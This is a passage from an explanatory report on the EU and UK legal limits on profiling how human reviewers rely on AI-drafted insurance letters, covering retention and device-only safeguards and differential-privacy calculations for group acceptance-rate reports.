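Under the GDPR, behavioural data are biometric only if technical processing allows them to uniquely identify someone or confirm their identity. Typing rhythm used to confirm a login would qualify, but a count of edits per letter would not. The AI Act's definition does not require identification. Under the Commission's guidelines, inferring emotions from how a person types uses biometric data and so falls within the ban, but inferring them from the text the person writes does not. A record of accepts and rejections is unlikely to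 be biometric under either law.

Complacency, as defined here, is a shortfall in checking, so it isn't an emotion. The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as fatigue. But the guidelines treat a school's use of emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited. A tool that infers from typing rhythm that a reviewer is bored would therefore risk being prohibited, while one that records that she never opened the customer's file would not. Developers who label a hidden state "trust" or "engagement" because it sounds better than "accepts often" could create a legal problem. The safety exception is unlikely to help them, because the guidelines confine it to protecting life and health, and most errors in insurance letters threaten neither.

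### What applies in December 2026

Many of the AI Act's duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that in 2026 the EU postponed those for most high-risk systems by 16 months but left the requirements for human oversight unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought time.

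| Rule | What it means for reliance profiles | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, EU and UK versions | Employers need a lawful basis, must inform staff and must limit what they collect and keep | In force |
| UK rules on automated decisions | A rubber-stamped significant decision counts as automated and needs safeguards | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, emotions at work | Employers may not infer emotions from biometric data, with medical and safety exceptions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
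| AI Act, transparency | Where an exception allows emotion recognition, users of the system must tell the people exposed to it | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversight that takes account of automation bias, retention of logs, notice to workers | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| ICO guidance on automated decisions | Explains what counts as meaningful involvement | Draft |
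| UK statutory code on AI and automated decisions | Will carry more weight than guidance | In preparation |

The ICO's draft dates from 31 March 2026, and the consultation on it ended on 29 May, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The ICO's *Technology* page listed the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

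The statutory code will take longer. The regulator was collecting evidence for it until 20 November, in a consultation on AI agents that also asked about logging (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A UK employer designing a review process now can treat the draft as a good indication of the regulator's thinking, but some details may change.

### What each safeguard still allows

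Cars provide a precedent for monitoring attention without building a profile. EU law requires new cars to warn drivers who seem drowsy or inattentive. Under the 2019 regulation behind this requirement, these systems must not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need within a "closed-loop system". The system must delete the data immediately after processing, and the carmaker may not give them to third parties, so a van driver's employer gets no record of her drowsiness.

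An AI tool could work the same way. Software on the reviewer's computer could estimate whether she is checking and tell only her. Unlike a car, it might have to remember several weeks of her work to learn what is normal for her. That history could stay on the computer too, though the employer probably owns the computer and could change the settings.

| Safeguard | What the company can still do | What it gives up | Remaining risk |
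| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates stay on the reviewer's device | Warn her while she works | Auditing the department or the detector | A later update starts sending reports |
| Deletion after 30 days | Warn her and investigate recent errors | Tracing an error that surfaces months later | Scores survive after the raw data have gone |
| Reports on groups only | Find a department, shift or AI version with a problem | Finding which person needs help | Small groups expose their members |
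| Separation from performance review | Coach individuals and adapt their software | Using the score for pay or discipline | The data still exist, and a new manager may want them |

These safeguards suit different purposes. A company that only wants to warn people can keep all the data on their devices. One that wants to know whether a new version of its AI has made reviewers careless can use group reports. Short retention works with both, but it limits estimates about individuals. At 50 letters a day and an error rate of 3%, a reviewer encounters about 33 errors in a month, and a reasonably precise estimate of how often she accepts errors may need about three times as many.

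Keeping reliance data out of performance reviews protects people least, because it relies on a promise. It may still do the most to prevent overrides made for show, since reviewers have little reason to fake an override if nobody will reward or punish them for it. A company can strengthen the promise by having a separate team hold the data and by writing the restriction into employment contracts. Only decisions about discipline and pay strictly require a score that a manager can connect to a name, and the evidence for such scores is weakest for those uses.

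### Hiding one person in an average

Group reports can reveal more than they appear to. Suppose a team of 20 has a mean acceptance rate of 91%. One member leaves, and the next report gives a mean of 92% for the remaining 19. If nobody else's rate has changed, anyone who has both reports can work out hers:

20 × 91% − 19 × 92% = 72%

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. Changing one person's data can then multiply the probability of any published result by at most *e* to the power ε, where ε is the method's privacy parameter. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7, so a colleague who thought there was a 50% chance that someone accepts everything could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the published figure. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise.

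For a mean acceptance rate, the calculation is short. Each person's rate lies between 0 and 1, so changing one person's data can move the mean of *n* people by at most 1/*n*. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/(*n*ε). Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale:

standard deviation = √2/(*n*ε)

| People in the group | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 | 95% of published figures fall within |
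| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 141 points | 300 points of the true rate |
| 20 | 7 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

The noise completely hides an individual's figure. For a team of 20, a reader could tell a mean of 50% from one of 90%, but not 88% from 92%. For a department of 500, the reported mean is almost exact. A company with small teams therefore has to combine them, publish less precise figures or accept weaker protection.

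Each additional report weakens the privacy protection. Fifty-two weekly reports with ε = 1 could together reveal as much as a single report with ε = 52, which guarantees practically no privacy. If the company divided a yearly total of ε = 1 equally among the weekly reports, each would have an ε of 1/52. The noise for 500 people would then have a standard deviation of nearly 15 points, so one annual report with ε = 1 would be much more useful.

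The calculation also assumes that staff trust whoever computes the mean, because that person or system sees the true rates. If they don't, each reviewer's device can add noise before sending the rate. Each individual figure carries noise of 141 points, but this partly cancels out in the average, leaving about 6 points for 500 people. That is 22 times as much noise as when a trusted party adds it once, but the employer never holds an accurate figure for anyone.

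A company can learn little about checking from an acceptance rate, however precisely it measures that rate. The same privacy noise works better when added to the detection rate for planted errors. Suppose a company plants one error for each of 500 reviewers and about half of them catch it. Chance alone gives the detection rate a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and with this many reviewers the privacy noise adds almost nothing to that. The company would learn how well the department catches errors, and the published figure would reveal very little about whether any particular reviewer had caught hers.
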